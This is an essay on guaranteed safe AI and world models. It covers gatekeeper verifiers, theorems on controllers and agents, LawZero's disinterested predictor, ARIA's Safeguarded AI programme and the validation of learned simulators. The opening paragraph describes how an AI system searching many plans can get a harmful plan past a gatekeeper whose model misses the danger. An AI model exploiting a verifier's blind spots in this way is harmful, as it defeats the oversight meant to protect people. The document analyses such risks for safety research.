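An AI system that searches for plans can make errors in the world model more dangerous. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of how such models fail, that optimization can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. If the gatekeeper's model overlooks the danger in one harmful plan out of 1,000, a single harmful plan has a 0.1% chance of passing. If the system tries 1,000 different harmful plans, and the model's oversights are independent, the chance that at least one passes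 is 63%. This can happen without the system intending any harm, as long as it keeps trying plans until one passes.

### The dispute over whether such models are possible

Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone will soon build good enough models of the things that worry people most. They point out that a proof is about symbols, and that physics and biology do not come with a complete set of rules. Engineers can prove that a Mars lander's software is free of certain bugs and still lose the lander to a defective transistor. Predicting whether a new virus will harm people would require a model of the human body's biology and a great deal of data about its present state. For a chatbot's answer, it is not even clear whose mind to model, since the reader may share it online or in a speech.

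They also ask how a customer could know that a proof describes the machine in front of them, let alone a chatbot they reach over the internet. Some have asked advocates to sketch a sound model of human psychology, or a specification that forbids a system from exploiting it, but nobody seems to have produced either.

Defenders reply that the model can be vague as long as it is *sound*, meaning that what really happens always lies within the range the model allows. A model that puts the temperature somewhere below 50 degrees can be sound without predicting the exact temperature. For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing a set of possible reactions and proving that the specification holds for every one.

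This works well for a pedestrian, who may step in any direction but cannot run at 100 km/h. A set of reactions wide enough to cover every reader of a chatbot, however, would include a bad reaction to almost any sentence, so the verifier would have to block nearly everything.

In an online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, a sceptic made the same point about software. If the model cannot distinguish safe code from code with an undiscovered security hole, the gatekeeper can never let any code run. Distinguishing them probably takes nearly as much intelligence as the AI system has.

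A defender answered that the model has to predict only the variables in the specification. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling the earth's climate. A guarantee that the AI never copies itself to an external computer might not need a very detailed model either. The sceptic replied that any chain of events can affect those variables, so limiting the model to them makes it no easier to build, just as a text predictor is no easier to build if it has to predict only lower-case text. The defender conceded that some specifications would need a very capable model but expected that in many cases people could leave out most of the complexity.

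Each of them seems right about different specifications. An earthquake damages a bridge mainly by shaking the ground under it, so an engineer who works from an upper limit on the shaking can ignore most other facts about the earth. If a computer's only network connection is a cable, everything it sends over the network must go through that cable. No one has found a similar bottleneck for persuasion. A sentence can affect a reader through their memories, their friends or what they read yesterday, so a model that omits these may also omit the harm.

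Wang and colleagues describe a related problem with some learned models, which keep only the information that helps with a task and so may leave out information that matters for safety. For example, a model that predicts delivery times well can leave out how close the robot comes to people's feet.

A wrong model does less damage if somebody notices the error in time. Defenders therefore want to compare the model's predictions with what happens in use, and to hand control to a simpler backup when the two diverge. In one design, the verifier only has to show, at each moment, that the backup could still recover after the next couple of steps, rather than that the main system is safe in the long run. This works for a drone that can always land, but not for sending an email or releasing a virus, which nobody can undo.

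Monitoring is useful even when there is a guarantee, because the guarantee is relative to the world model and monitoring tests that model. One critic has remarked that monitoring would be pointless if people believed they had a guarantee. The remark overlooks this, but it is a good reason to be careful with the word "guaranteed".

A suggestion for DNA synthesis machines avoids most of the modelling. The machine would make only sequences on a list that a biosafety board has approved, and engineers would prove that nobody can make it produce anything else. The specification then concerns the machine's outputs. The board still has to know which sequences are dangerous, but it can take its time and leave out anything doubtful.

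Dalrymple and colleagues answer all these objections more generally by arguing that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model merely makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the beliefs down, but doing so does not make them true. They also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But this may show only that the AI system would have such a model, which does not help a verifier that lacks one.

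### Theorems about controllers and agents

Some researchers make the stronger claim that anything able to control its surroundings must contain a model of them. Three theorems are relevant, but they prove quite different things.

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the *good regulator theorem* in "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Their regulator sees the state of a system and chooses an action, and the state and action together determine an outcome. A good regulator keeps the *entropy* of the outcome, a measure of how widely the probabilities are spread, as low as possible.

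The proof starts with a regulator that, in some state, switches at random between two actions with different outcomes. As the probability of choosing one action goes from 0 to 1, the entropy follows a concave curve, so it is lowest at 0 or 1. The regulator therefore does better by always choosing one of the two. If the actions have the same outcome, always choosing one is simpler and no worse. The simplest optimal regulator thus has one fixed action for each state, and Conant and Ashby call this assignment a model of the system.

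Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that a regulator can assign the same action to every state. Suppose a cellar stays at 12 degrees in any weather as long as the door is shut. A device that always keeps the door shut is then a perfect regulator, yet it contains no information about the weather. A regulator counts as "good" here if the outcome has the lowest possible entropy, even if that outcome is undesirable. A heater that kept a nursery at exactly 60 degrees would meet this definition.

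Engineers sometimes rely too heavily on this theorem. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) cites it for the claim that any system that interacts with the world must have a predictive model of the relevant parts. Conant and Ashby did not prove that claim, though it may be sensible engineering.

Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham's *internal model principle*, from 1976, is more specific about what a controller must contain. Suppose a cruise control is meant to hold a car's speed on a slope. Let *x* be the amount by which the car is too slow, *d* the constant drag of the slope, and *u* the extra push from the engine, in units where *x* changes at the rate *d* − *u*. If the controller sets *u* = *kx*, the car settles where *kx* = *d*, so it stays too slow by *d*/*k*. If the controller also keeps a running total *I* of past errors and sets *u* = *kx* + *cI*, with *k*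 and *c* positive, the car settles at *x* = 0, because *I* changes whenever *x* is not zero. At that point *cI* = *d*, so the running total represents the slope.

Francis and Wonham proved that this is unavoidable for linear systems. If a feedback controller removes the error completely, and keeps doing so when the properties of the car change slightly, it must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. The copy can be a component that holds a constant value if the disturbance is constant, or an oscillator of the same frequency if the disturbance is a regular oscillation. This is a real but tiny model of part of the environment. A controller that may leave a small error does not need it, because a large enough *k* makes *d*/*k* as small as required.

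Richens and colleagues prove something much closer to what people usually mean by a world model. Their agent receives a goal made of up to *n* sub-goals, and its probability of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They show that anyone who can see how it acts on different goals can work out how the environment behaves.

Suppose a button opens a door with some unknown probability. An agent may pursue either of two goals: that the door opens at most 30 times in 100 presses, or that it opens more than 30 times. A competent agent pursues the likelier goal, and the goals can be set up so that its first action shows which one it chose. Repeating this with other numbers in place of 30 shows the number at which the agent switches from one goal to the other. If that number is about 30, the door opens about 30% of the time.

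If *P* is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the error of the recovered estimate is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an agent with δ = 10% and *n* = 101, the estimate of a 50% probability is accurate to within about 7.5 percentage points. The error shrinks as *n* grows, so even an agent that often fails must have learned an accurate model if it can do reasonably well at very long tasks. A second theorem shows that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not have learned anything about these probabilities.

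The researchers also tried a version of the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell as the agents mastered longer goals.

### A model in the agent and a model for the verifier

Richens and colleagues suggest extracting an agent's world model and using it to make the agent safer. This would be valuable because the most capable agents would yield the most accurate models. But a verifier who wants to rely on such a model faces several problems.

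To use the error bound, the verifier must know δ, which depends on the real environment because it compares the agent's success there with the best possible success. A medical agent that had never encountered the faulty tablets would yield a model in which every tablet contains 10 mg. The theorem would still hold, because the agent would fail its competence condition in the world with the faulty tablets. But the agent's choices would look the same in both worlds, so the verifier could not tell that the condition had failed. Richens and colleagues show that if the agent merely acts well by the standards of its own model, their method returns that model, accurate or not.

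The bound is also weakest for rare events, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster is often what matters most for safety. With the same *n* and δ, the estimate for a transition with a probability of 0.1% may be off by 0.47 percentage points, nearly five times the probability itself, so the agent may never have learned about that transition.

The theorem further assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. This excludes death and other irreversible harm, so the proof does not cover an environment in which a wrong dose kills. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole state of the environment, whereas doctors always work with partial information.

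There is therefore good reason to give a verifier its own model. Wang and colleagues require a learned model used as an evaluator to be independent of the system it judges, because a model that shares data or components with that system can share its mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how engineers handle this in cars, where the perception system uses machine learning to build a model of the road. A *guard* can check each driving decision by simulating it, but if the guard uses the same model, it will miss any pedestrian the perception system missed.

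Bloomfield and Rushby's solution is a guard with a simpler model that engineers can fully check. Automatic emergency braking needs little more than a radar and the laws of vehicle motion, and engineers can give strong assurance for a narrow task such as preventing forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. But the brake protects against nothing else, and it can cause a rear-end collision by braking hard for a cardboard box. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore propose an intermediate safety system with a different learned model, which might change lanes earlier. They claim only that this system should reduce how often the emergency brake has to act, and do not claim strong assurance for it.

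### LawZero's disinterested predictor

LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants to build a general predictor that a guard could rely on. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a design and a safety argument for this predictor. It estimates the probability that a statement is true, given a fixed dataset. It is meant to approximate the *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities that follow from the prior assumptions and the data.

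Two features of the training are supposed to keep the predictor honest. First, most text enters the training data as a record that somebody made a claim, so the predictor learns "the author wrote that the drug is safe" and has to estimate separately whether the drug is safe. Second, training never rewards a prediction for what happens after people act on it. The predictor may forecast the effects of its own answers, but its training does not favour answers with one effect over answers with another. This is what the paper means by "disinterested".

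A guardrail then uses the predictor to compare the risk of harm if the system gives an answer with the risk if it gives none, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. This is sometimes more sensible than a fixed bound. Suppose an untreated patient has a 5% risk of serious harm. The fixed bound of 0.3% would block the 20 mg dose, which has a 0.5% risk, but the comparison would allow it because treatment cuts the patient's risk to about a tenth.

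The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, one whose answers would cause too much harm despite the guardrail. It has the form

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any one score on the training objective, among the predictors that random initialization could produce. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000.

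Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small. Major harm would require the predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and few random predictors would do that. Training does not reward effects on the world, so it should not directly favour those few. This reasoning is plausible, but most of the safety depends on the two numbers, and the theorem does not supply them.

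The theorem also doesn't cover a single wrong dose, because it applies only to harms that take many coordinated errors or very large ones. The paper excludes misuse and honest mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power. It specifies what the software that prepares the data must achieve, but doesn't give a complete algorithm. Most importantly here, the guarantee is relative to the posterior, not to the truth. If the data contain no sign of the factory's mistake, the predictor will give the same answer whether or not the mistake happened. It can still assign a probability to the tablets being faulty, and if that probability is high enough, the guardrail will hold back the advice until somebody has checked.

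### The course of the Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, a programme funded by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was to be the largest test of the gatekeeper idea. It started in 2024 under David Dalrymple and aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

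In November 2025, ARIA dropped the part of the programme that would have funded a team to train specialized AI for this purpose. Dalrymple explains in the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI companies' models had improved faster than expected, so many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive anyway. ARIA instead put the money into mathematical tools that such models could use. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure.

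By May 2026, Nora Ammann was directing the programme. In its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, she puts the transferred money at £18 million and writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027.

These changes do not show that gatekeepers fail, since nobody had built the planned general version. ARIA said it made the changes because AI was progressing quickly and the programme needed to have an effect sooner. The new starting point also suits formal methods better, because much of a firewall's environment is software and network traffic, which people can describe exactly. Power grids and clinical trials are still among the intended uses, and the programme still funds work on a common language for models that mix software, physics and uncertainty.

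Ammann also expects that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and the assumptions about the world, so people will need to check those most carefully.

### Validating learned simulators

Many developers now use machine learning to build the world model itself. A video-generating model can generate video of how a street will look after a self-driving car turns left, and a tester can let the car drive through these simulated streets. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* that testers used to judge an untrusted driving system with a trusted simulator, but now they also need to test the simulator.

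A world model used to test driving systems learns mostly from recordings of human drivers, who rarely swerve into oncoming traffic. It may predict the results of ordinary driving well but be poor at predicting what follows actions that people avoid. The system under test may take those actions, and its test result then depends on predictions that nobody has checked.

Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence, each of which requires the ones before it.

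| Level | What the simulator's developers must show |
|---|---|
| 0 | The imagined scenes look realistic and hold together over time |
| 1 | Different actions lead to correspondingly different scenes |
| 2 | Reactions match reality within declared limits, and the simulator refuses to judge cases outside them |
| 3 | Testers can tell the simulator's failures from the driving system's |
| 4 | Within the limits, good results in simulation predict good results in reality |

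They applied the lower levels to two driving simulators, Vista and Epona. The one with better video quality was worse at following the commanded actions. Two simulators are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that realistic video does not prove that a simulator is reliable.

The higher levels are mostly still plans. There is no general procedure for declaring a simulator's limits and detecting when a test exceeds them. One suggested tool, conformal prediction, again assumes exchangeability. Level 3 needs records of real failures, which are scarce. Even at level 4, the evidence is a correlation between simulated and real results, which can be strong over ordinary trips when the simulator misses rare crashes.

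### Generated models with nothing to compare them to

Language models can also write a world model as a program or a table, which people can at least read. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to turn descriptions of situations into formal games. Each game had to list the participants, possible states, available actions and the probabilities of what happens next.

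The researchers had written reference models for nine simple games with known rules. Of 135 generated models, 134 passed a strict mechanical audit, which checked, for example, that the probabilities added up to 1 and that every action led to a state that existed. Only 28 of the 134 had the same structure as the reference. The main fault was structure that the reference did not contain.

The other 106 were not necessarily wrong. The comparison ignores differences in names but penalizes splitting one state into two, which can be harmless. Claude Opus 5 matched the reference in one of 27 attempts and the much older Llama 3.3 in nine, so the score may partly reflect how much detail a language model tends to add. The experiment does show that passing the audit is very weak evidence of matching the intended game.

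Real situations are harder, because usually nobody has a reference. In one of the study's scenarios, a robot arranges the seating for a corporate dinner in Riyadh. The host company wants men and women to sit together, but an employee privately tells the robot that the venue prefers to separate them. People could reasonably model this in several ways. Naming the country in such scenarios changed the structure of the result for most of the language models.

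Without a reference, Djaffal and colleagues can still examine a generated model's shape, such as how many branches it has and which states it can reach. They acknowledge that this cannot show that a model is wrong. They have designed a review in which people mark what each model must and must not include, but they have not yet carried it out and so far use automatic checks of the content instead.

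An audit of this sort checks consistency, so it can pass a model that is consistent but wrong, just as consistency checks on a system's answers can pass wrong answers. A model in which every tablet contains 10 mg and a model in which every tablet contains 100 mg can both have probabilities that add up to 1 and no unreachable states. A gatekeeper would approve the two tablets a day with the first model and block them with the second. To find out which model is right, somebody has to measure what is in a tablet.
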